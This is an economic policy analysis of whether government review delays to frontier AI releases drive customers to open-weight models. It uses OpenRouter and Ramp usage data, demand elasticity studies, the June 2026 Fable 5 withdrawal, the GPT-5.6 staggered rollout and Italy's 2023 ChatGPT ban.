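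A customer choosing between models cares about the best closed model on sale, which may be newer than the one an open model has just matched. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. If closed developers release a better model every 84 days and the lag is 120 days, then without a review an open model matches each closed model 36 days after that model's successor appears, so open models are always behind. A 30-day delay to every closed release cuts the 36 days to 6. With a 60-day delay, the open model arrives 24 days before the successor, and for those 24 days customers can download a model as good as anything the closed developers sell. If the delay is 60 days but β is 0.5, the open model again arrives 6 days after the successor, so it is still always behind.

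A longer review can therefore matter much more than a short one, at least for customers who would switch only to an equal model.

### Whether the gap would keep closing

Staggered releases, in which approved users get a model before the public does, shorten open models' lag behind publicly available closed models only once if the delay is constant. If the lag is 120 days and every closed release reaches the public 60 days late, the lag falls to 60 days when the policy starts and stays there, because each later closed model is also 60 days late. A common argument in June 2026, that staggered releases would let open models keep closing the gap, is therefore only partly right.

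The lag would keep shrinking if review delays kept growing. Delays of 30, 60 and then 90 days would leave exclusive periods of 90, 60 and 30 days. Delays could grow if a small agency fell further behind as developers submitted more models, although a fixed deadline would prevent this. The lag would also keep shrinking if reviews slowed the development of closed models, perhaps because lost sales left less money for training the next one. Critics who expect open models to keep catching up need evidence for one of these effects, which an estimate of the current lag does not provide.

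The measured trends also don't show whether vetting narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models. The narrowing that AISI found in hacking began before the executive order of June 2026, so the order cannot have caused it. Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag in general capability show a slight increase. Raschka's figure for the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but two releases from one company are too few to establish a trend.

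### The lead inside the laboratories

All these figures understate closed developers' own lead over open models. If a developer finishes a model h days before its planned release, its lead is L + h, or 150 days when L = 120 and h = 30. If β is 0, a 60-day review leaves that lead at 150 days but cuts the time the public has the model before open models catch up from 120 days to 60. The public also waits 90 days for a model that the developer can already use. There is little evidence on the size of h. Raschka says only that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

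Early access gives other organisations some of this lead. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and describe the limited release as a head start over attackers. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

Whether a review shortens this preparation time depends on who can use the model during the review. If approved defenders get the model while the public waits, they keep their full head start over anyone who relies on open models. If everyone outside the developer and the government has to wait, a 60-day delay leaves defenders with 60 fewer days to prepare, unless open-weight releases are delayed too.

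### Distillation

The value of β depends on how much open developers rely on closed models. The most direct link is distillation, in which a rival sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The rival cannot do this until it has access to the closed model, so a review also delays any progress that depends on distilling the new release.

Most of the evidence that leading open developers distill closed models consists of accusations. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5, so any distillation from that model must have been quick and probably came late in training.

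Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. He argues that Kimi K3's hacking results fit the accusation, The Decoder reports. A distilled model could well be weak at hacking if the original refused to answer questions about it. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking, which would produce the same results.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. It also reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026 and that closed developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which makes the outputs less useful for training. If open models fall further behind in 2027, that might suggest they had depended on distillation. But the United States tightened its chip controls at about the same time,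 so it would be hard to tell whether those controls or the barriers to distillation were responsible.

None of this gives a number for β. It is probably below 1, because open developers can keep distilling older closed models during a review and make progress through their own research. It may be above 0 even without distillation, because a closed release shows competitors what is possible.

The critics' case against vetting is weaker if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models, because delaying an American release would then also delay its open-weight rivals and do little to narrow the gap. The laboratories deny this dependence. If their denials are true, their models will arrive on schedule whatever American reviewers do, which strengthens the critics' case.

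## Usage data: how readily customers switch between closed and open models

An open-weight model that catches up within months can draw customers away only if they are willing to switch. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of closed and open models and publishes usage counts for each. Open models on OpenRouter cost far less than closed ones of similar ability, yet through 2025 most use stayed with closed models. That changed early in 2026, about four months before the US restrictions in June, and the companies that switched mostly cited price.

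### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to any model on its list through a single connection. It measures their use in tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for AI models. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from a model developer, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Its customers are mostly people who build applications, many of them at start-ups. Programming made up nearly half of recent tokens in the data from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), and roleplay and technology made up about 15% each.

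These customers also chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching. Nagle and Yue therefore expect OpenRouter's data to overstate how much the wider market uses open models, although the data exclude people who run open models at home. A hospital with a three-year contract for a closed model would presumably switch more slowly than a start-up on OpenRouter.

Token counts also make open models look more important commercially than they are. Nagle and Yue calculate that open models processed about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but brought in only 4% of its revenue. In one September week, closed models from the ten largest developers earned $4.2 million and open ones $142,000. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's tokens nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%.

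Free offers distort the counts too. Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI, gained a large share of OpenRouter usage within a week of its release in August 2025, partly because a popular coding application offered it for free.

Studies of the same platform, OpenRouter, disagree about open models' share of tokens in 2025. Nagle and Yue found a share of 15% to 30% between May and September. Demirer and colleagues report that it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, but they write in their introduction that it was consistently below 30%. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, report steady growth to about a third by late 2025. They work for OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, and had access to records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Because the estimates vary this much, a difference of a few percentage points between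 two studies is weak evidence that usage changed.

### The price gap

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, controlling for their scores on an index of ability, their age and several other features. In their regression, an open model costs about 87% less than a comparable closed one (openness lowers the log of the price by 2.00, and e⁻² ≈ 0.13). Other versions of the regression give discounts of 85% to 91%.

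Competition among hosting providers explains much of the gap. In late 2025, 14 open models had at least ten providers each, while most closed models had a single seller.

Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80% of tokens at roughly six times the price of open models, even though open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Some customers paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. If all of those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching could have saved the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025, though they extrapolated from a platform with under 1% of the market.

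The usage data don't show why these customers stayed. The effort and expense of switching, trust in a familiar brand and wariness of foreign models could all contribute. Demirer and colleagues point out that the benchmarks may also miss qualities customers care about.

This reluctance makes it unlikely that many customers would leave over a short delay to a new model. It is less likely to keep them if the model they already use is withdrawn. Customers who stay with a closed model to avoid rewriting software would then have to change that software anyway, and the open model's lower price may count for more.

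### Where a new model's customers come from

If a review delays a new model, the customers who would have switched to it keep using their current models for a while. Studies of past releases can indicate which models those are.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of two open models, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.1, did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use, so it seems to have expanded the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern, though at the time Google offered only a free version with limits on use.

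Demirer and colleagues extended this work to later releases. They found that Claude 3.5 lost almost exactly as much use as Claude 3.7 gained, and that Claude 4 Sonnet took its early use from Claude 3.7. If a review had held back either new model, most of its early customers would probably have kept using the older Claude model rather than switching to an open-weight one.

The method is fairly crude, however, because it assumes that nothing else happened at the time of the release and that the release did not bring people to OpenRouter. Total use also grew about fivefold during the three months Fradkin studied, so a rival could have lost some customers to a new model while its total use kept rising.

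How easily a customer could switch also depends on whether it already uses more than one model. Fradkin found that popular applications use a mix of models. Among users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But each user may have a favourite, so a mix across an application does not mean that individual users switch between models.

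Demirer and colleagues studied records of individual firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their use to one model, so they seem more likely to have been experimenting with other models than keeping a backup ready. Azure sold few popular models except OpenAI's during those years, so the records would not show a second model that a firm kept with another cloud company.

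### Why the price studies disagree

Two of the OpenRouter studies seem to give very different values for the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its cost. Along the trend line, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.05 to −0.07. They concluded that demand responds little to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a 10% price cut would raise use by about 11%.

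The trend line compares different models, so it is not a demand curve. Suppose a $2 model and a 20-cent model each process 100 units a day, and the $2 model is much better. A line through those two points is flat, which implies that price has no effect. Yet the $2 model might lose half its use if its price rose to $3. The line mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality, and the use a model gains from being better can hide the use it loses from a higher price.

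Demirer and colleagues removed quality from the comparison by looking only at companies that host the same open model. Their equation is, in simplified form:

log Q = β·log P + speed and other service features + (model × day) + (model × host)

Q is the number of tokens a host sells of a given model on a given day, and P is the price it charges. The model-by-day term controls for everything that affects a model on that day, including its quality and any publicity, and the model-by-host term controls for lasting differences between hosts. The estimate of β therefore comes from hosts changing their prices relative to one another. It is −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

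Quality differences distort the estimate if they are not controlled for. When Demirer and colleagues used the same data but controlled only for the date and the service features, their estimate shrank to −0.55.

But −1.11 measures how readily customers switch between companies that host the same open model, which should be much easier than switching from Claude to DeepSeek. The estimate excludes closed models because their sellers rarely differ on price. Some of the switching may also come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to a cheaper host, rather than from customers' decisions. The estimate therefore doesn't show that customers would leave closed models for open ones.

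### Switching between the closed and open groups

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, an NYU thesis (Lisk, 2026), comes closest to measuring movement between closed and open models. It covers 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026.

Individual models almost never change price, so they offer little evidence of how customers respond to price changes. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its budget models. A product's average price changes when new models join it or customers shift between the models in it. Lisk then sorted the products into an open group and a closed group and estimated σ (sigma), a number usually between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly competition stays inside each group. A value of 0 means the grouping makes no difference, and a value close to 1 means customers hardly ever switch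 between open and closed products.

The estimate of σ is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.87. If a product's price rises by 10%, its use falls by about 8%. Use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, and use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

Lisk does not report a diversion ratio (λ in the break-even formula), but the standard formula for this kind of model gives one. For a closed product that becomes slightly more expensive, the share of its lost use that goes to open models is:

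λ = (1 − σ)·O ÷ [1 − σ·w − (1 − σ)·s]

Here O is open models' share of the whole market, w is the product's share of closed use on OpenRouter, and s is the product's share of the whole market. Lisk assumes OpenRouter is half of the relevant market, and open models had about 21% of the tokens in the data, so O is about 0.11. For a product with a fifth of closed use on OpenRouter, w is 0.2 and s is about 0.08. The result is roughly 3%. About 84% of the lost use goes to other closed products, and the rest leaves OpenRouter or stops.

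With σ at 0, the share going to open models would be 12%, so the separation between the two groups cuts it by about three quarters. If open models had 60% of OpenRouter's tokens and σ stayed the same, the share would be about 8%. These values are far below the 25% to 70% at which vetting began to backfire in the earlier worked examples, but they cover only ordinary customers, not people who intend harm.

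I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on the 3%. Lisk divided the models into open and closed groups in advance. Open models are also cheaper and are used for different tasks, so the apparent barrier could partly be one between cheap and expensive models. The results also depend on the assumed size of the market. If OpenRouter is assumed to be 40% of the market instead of half, competition within groups goes from about 13 times as strong as competition between them to 52 times. If it is assumed to be a third, σ comes out above 1, which makes no sense. The data stop in February 2026, just as American companies' use of Chinese models reached a new level.

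### A price rise is not a loss of access

None of these studies covers customers who lost access to a model. A small price rise drives away only the customers who were closest to leaving, whereas a withdrawal drives away everyone, including people who would have paid ten times as much. Those people may care more about quality and so choose another leading closed model, or they may have stayed to avoid the work and expense of switching, which they now have to take on anyway. An elasticity can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

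Withdrawing a model can also make customers value one that nobody can take back, and this effect would not appear in usage data from a period when access seemed secure.

Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would give a randomly chosen group of users access to a model, but they had no such experiment. The American government's intervention of June 2026 comes closest, although it did not choose the affected customers at random.

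How long customers stay away also matters. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked whether people who started using a model in a given month came back to it later. About 40% of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, well above the share for people who started later. They attribute this to customers building their systems around the first model that solves their problem and then having little reason to switch.

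If that is right, a delayed closed model could permanently lose some customers to an open model that solved their problem first. So far, however, DeepSeek has struggled to keep a stable group of early users for its models, although some people who left returned after trying alternatives.

### The shift in early 2026

American companies' use of Chinese models jumped in February 2026. The table shows these models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter. The first three rows are from a July 2026 CNBC report, as relayed by Human Progress and Quartz (2026), and the last is from Fortune (2026).

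| Period | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% on average |
| Twelve months before the jump | 11% on average |
| Each week from 8 February to early July 2026 | above 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58% |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to the newspaper Dawn.

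The June restrictions cannot have caused a jump that came four months earlier. They might have contributed to the rise from 46% to 58%, but Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in June. Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, told CNBC that customers adopted GLM-5.2 faster than any other model it tracked in 2026. In the first full week after launch, the model's daily token use on Vercel grew about 27-fold. Because the restrictions and the release came in the same month, their effects are hard to separate in monthly figures.

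The earlier trend is also hard to project forward. Demirer and colleagues report that open models gained ground until August 2025, then lost ground until December, before surging in 2026. A projection from the autumn of 2025 would show open models declining, while one from the spring of 2026 would show them rising sharply, so any estimate of displacement in June would depend heavily on the period chosen.

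The three American companies' share could also have fallen without customers leaving. If total use on OpenRouter grew by more than two thirds between January and June, they processed more tokens in June than in January, even though their share fell from 55% to 33%. Growth on that scale is plausible, since Lisk counted 9.9 trillion tokens in the last week of the data, in February, and Fortune put the weekly total above 20 trillion by August. Much of the shift could therefore be new work that went to Chinese models from the start. "Chinese" and "open-weight" are also different categories, though the most popular Chinese models on OpenRouter are mostly open.

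Spending data from outside OpenRouter point the same way but show a much smaller change. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks how many of its customers pay for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models. Their share of the businesses that spend money on AI rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, Fortune (2026) reports. This measure counts businesses, not tokens, so heavy and light users count equally. It could also miss firms that get open models from a large cloud company or run them on their own computers. Even so, the data suggest that most American businesses have not switched to open models.

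### The reasons companies give

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, as its founder, Flo Crivello, announced in June 2026. He told NPR in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy had spent more on Anthropic than on anything else, including payroll for more than two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper. Comparing Lindy's usage in May and July would show a customer leaving Anthropic around the time of the government's intervention, although by Crivello's account the intervention had nothing to do with the move.

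Uber's chief executive said the company had spent its AI budget for the year in a single quarter, though Uber did not tell NPR whether it uses Chinese models. According to Quartz, an OpenRouter analyst said the leading Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Parkiet's *Chińskie modele AI podbijają USA*, citing the CNBC report, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that American companies used to adopt AI regardless of the model but now watch costs much more closely.

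These accounts come from people who chose to talk to reporters, not from a survey, and several of those people sell access to open models. But the accounts are consistent with the size of the price gap and the timing of the shift.

Most of the customers who switched for price also seem not to be the ones that vetting would affect. Eugene Cheah, who runs the hosting provider Featherless, told NPR that many of his customers are content to stay one generation behind the frontier. A delay to the newest closed model would not affect them. In December 2025, at least 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the ability index that Demirer and colleagues use, when the best model scored above 0.7. A rule limited to frontier models would not have affected most of that use.

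Many companies that switch also remain visible to a hosting provider. NPR reports that they often use Chinese models through American providers, which keeps their data in the United States.

A few people do name access as a reason. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Anthropic's Fable 5 in June was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said anything built on one frontier model becomes less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Neither told Dawn that he had moved his company's work to an open model.

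## Observed cases: what happened when access to a leading model was cut off

In June 2026, the US government restricted two leading closed models within two weeks of each other, and customers lost access. Use of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models rose sharply in the same month. The restrictions probably explain only a small part of that rise, though the public data are too coarse to be sure.

### The restrictions of June 2026

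Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

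The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

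On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

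OpenAI's case was milder. On 26 June, it released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that it limited the preview at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Talks about the release began before the Anthropic order, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

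CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

The first case was an export-control order and the second was a request, so neither was a routine safety review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers in this way. The GPT-5.6 case is much closer to pre-release vetting, because the government tested the model before its public launch, which came 13 days after the preview. The Fable 5 case shows how customers respond when a model they have just started using disappears overnight.

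Even that disruption was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, so few companies can have built much around it, and customers could return to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, without changing supplier.

### OpenRouter traffic in June

The most detailed public figures come from *Quantitative Analysis*, a 2026 blog post that counts the prompt tokens (the text customers send to a model) passing through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most. The table gives each company's share of the weekly total, but combines four Chinese companies that the blog post lists separately.

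| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Total tokens | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

Anthropic's share shrank, as the blog post concludes, but the figures don't establish its other conclusion, that GLM took most of the lost share.

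The post's weekly figures for GLM seem to count only GLM-5.2 and leave out the older GLM-5.1. Customers were already sending GLM-5.1 about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the post's daily figures. That is 0.44 trillion a week, or nearly 2% of the total. With both models included, GLM rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens in the first week to 2.3 trillion in the fourth, a gain of about 1.9 trillion.

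Anthropic's weekly traffic also rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens at the start of the month to 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release, then fell to 5.63 trillion by the fourth week. Its market share fell below the first week's level because the market had grown by a third.

The percentages also add up inconsistently. In the first two weeks, the listed companies total almost exactly 100%, which leaves no room for GLM-5.1 or for other developers such as Moonshot and xAI. In the fourth week they total 95%. The figures may cover only the most popular models, or the counting method may have changed from week to week. Either way, a change of one or two percentage points could come from the counting.

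The June shares of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in the table average about 31%, close to the 33% that AFP reported for the month. Both figures are for OpenRouter, though, so their agreement is weak evidence about the wider market.

### How much of GLM's gain could have come from Anthropic

The answer depends on how much traffic Anthropic would have had in the fourth week if the government had not intervened. The table covers three possible levels of that traffic, all on the assumption that every token Anthropic lost went to GLM.

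| Anthropic's fourth week without the order | Tokens lost | Share of GLM's gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Same traffic as in the second week | 0.32 trillion | 17% |
| Same share as in the first week | 0.48 trillion | 25% |
| Same share as in the second week | 0.99 trillion | 52% |

Calculating GLM's gain from the published 6.7%, which leaves out GLM-5.1's remaining traffic, gives 1.7 trillion tokens and changes the three results to 19%, 28% and 58%.

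The true figure could be higher than any of these, because Fable 5 was available for only four of the seven days in the second week. If the whole increase in Anthropic's share that week came from those four days, its share on those days was about 22%. If its share would have stayed at that level without the cutoff, Anthropic's loss could explain nearly three quarters of GLM's gain.

That seems unlikely, because Fable 5 doesn't appear to have been popular enough. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses billing data from customers of Ramp, an expenses company, found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return. If Fable 5 had the same share of Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic in the second week of June, it accounted for about 0.36 trillion tokens, or a fifth of GLM's gain. Its share may have been higher in June, since it came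 back with tighter usage limits, but it would have to have been several times higher to explain most of GLM's growth.

These percentages show how much of GLM's growth customers leaving Anthropic would explain if the diversion ratio (λ) in the break-even formula were 100%. They are not estimates of λ, and the traffic data fit almost any value of it. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens between the second and fourth weeks, nearly twice what Anthropic lost, so all of the customers who left Anthropic could have gone to another closed model.

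GLM could also have drawn customers from other Chinese models. Over the same two weeks, MiniMax lost about 0.9 trillion tokens and Tencent about 0.4 trillion, although no American order had affected either company. Both lost more than Anthropic did. The five Chinese companies on the list, including Z.ai, together had 66.8% of traffic in the first week and 65.8% in the fourth. Some of the developers missing from the list are Chinese, so the true Chinese share may have risen, but by no more than about four percentage points. Most of the shift that the blog post describes as from Anthropic to GLM could therefore have been between Chinese models, most of which are already open-weight.

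### Three days without GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June and published its weights the next day. The blog post describes this as one day after the order, but by its own dates the gap was four days. The gap is useful because for three full days customers had neither Fable 5 nor GLM-5.2.

Use of GLM did not rise during those days. GLM-5.1 received 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, compared with a daily average of 63 billion before the order. On Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, traffic to the two GLM models rose to 262 billion tokens. It reached 600 billion on Wednesday and later settled at around 330 billion a day.

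Much of the initial jump went to the older model, GLM-5.1, which received 346 billion tokens on Wednesday, more than GLM-5.2, and was back to 67 billion by Friday. The blog post suggests that coding tools may have sent requests to GLM-5.1 automatically when the new model was unavailable, or that developers were trying both, but it has no logs that would show which explanation is right.

If losing Fable 5 had been enough to send customers to GLM, at least some should have moved by Monday. The timing suggests customers came for the new model. But the evidence covers only one working day, and some companies would have needed longer to react. GLM-5.1 also may not have been good enough to attract people who had just been using Fable 5.

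Customers may also have chosen a different open-weight model. DeepSeek's traffic rose by about 1 trillion tokens in the week after the order, then fell by the same amount the following week. Customers might have moved to DeepSeek first and then to GLM-5.2. The change might also be ordinary variation, since MiniMax's weekly traffic moved by similar amounts when there was no restriction.

GLM-5.2 could have become popular without a government order, because it was capable, cheap and available in software developers already used. According to the blog post, it cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, and two popular coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, offered it on the day of its release. The saving on a whole task was smaller, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. The post also cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that Chinese models'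 global market share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek's R1 release, a larger increase than GLM's in June.

### The change between May and June

The Economist reported, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished, that OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and top Chinese developers about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled.

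If each group had 50 units of use in May, the American group had about 83 in June and the Chinese group 150, so the Chinese share of their combined use rose from half to nearly two thirds. The weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* already put the Chinese share at about two thirds by 2–8 June, before the government had restricted anything. The two sources may count tokens differently, but unless the difference is large, most of the rise came before the order.

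The American total also rose in the month of the withdrawal. Anthropic may have grown less than it otherwise would have, but OpenRouter's customers did not abandon American models.

Google is a useful comparison because the government restricted none of its models. Its share on OpenRouter fell by 3.2 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks of June, about twice Anthropic's fall of 1.5 points. Whatever drew customers away from Google probably affected Anthropic too, so even Anthropic's fall may have had little to do with the order.

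### What companies said and what they bought

The Economist reports that the loss of Fable 5 led many companies to examine their dependence on a single developer and to experiment with open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called it a "shot across the bow". AFP found the same worry in interviews published by Dawn. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI told AFP that a large company might have chosen either Anthropic or OpenAI a year and a half earlier, but now "no one buys only one".

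These accounts make it plausible that some companies tried open-weight models because of the order. But they are also about keeping a second supplier, which companies can do without leaving the first. An analyst interviewed by Reuters and quoted in the blog post expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 without replacing their existing models overnight.

Spending records fit that description. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, when its best model was unavailable for more than half the month. That month, 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI used platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models. Of the businesses on those platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic.

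Ramp's figures rule out a mass departure from Anthropic, but they would miss a good deal of switching. A business counts as an Anthropic customer if it pays for anything, so one that moved half its work to GLM-5.2 would still be in the 42.4%. A business with a monthly subscription would also have paid for June whether or not Fable 5 was working.

There is also no sign that businesses left Anthropic later. The share paying for it rose to 43.5% in July and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, to 43.8% in August. Use of the platforms that offer open models grew by 0.2 points in July, versus about 0.25 points a month from January to June, so the restrictions did not noticeably speed up that growth.

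No public source tracks whether individual Fable 5 customers came back. Fable 5 sold poorly after its return. In July it accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models, while Opus 4.8, which had stayed available throughout, accounted for 28%, according to Ramp data reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Customers who stayed with Opus 4.8 were still using a closed model, so they don't count as having switched to open-weight models.

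Fable 5 had also changed when it came back. Anthropic had trained a stricter filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they had to buy credits to use it. Ramp thinks the main obstacle was price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Low sales in July are therefore poor evidence that the interruption itself drove people away.

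### The delay to GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 case is more relevant to vetting but has produced less evidence. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the preview was available only through the company's API and its coding tool, Codex. ChatGPT users had to wait, but nobody lost a model they were already using. The blog post's OpenRouter figures stop at the end of June, four days after the preview began, so they don't cover most of the delay.

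GPT-5.6 sold well once it was public. In Ramp's July data, the flagship model, Sol, made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose slightly, to 39.7%. Willison quotes a press report that credits the July launch with lifting OpenAI's revenue after a slow start to the year. Sales might have been higher without the delay, but the 13-day wait clearly did not make customers lose interest. These sales are much weaker evidence about the effect of a 60-day review, which would leave more time for an open-weight competitor to appear.

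The request also affected OpenAI's cheaper models, since the preview restrictions covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol, its most capable model. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the delay postponed a price cut for customers who did not need frontier capability. Since the companies that had moved to Chinese models mostly cited cost, holding back the cheap models may encourage more switching than holding back the flagship. A review could avoid this by letting a developer release its weaker models while testing continues on the strongest.

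### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

Unlike the June episode, Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT had a comparison group. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. The rest of Europe kept access, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, did this with the public activity of about 1,800 software developers in Italy and 6,400 in Austria and France. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as:

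(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as seasonal ones. The result estimates the effect of the ban if Italian developers would have followed the same path as the others without it.

The paper's main finding was that Italian developers' output, measured as the chance that a developer published a finished version of some software on a given day, fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. For developers who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance was normally 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%.

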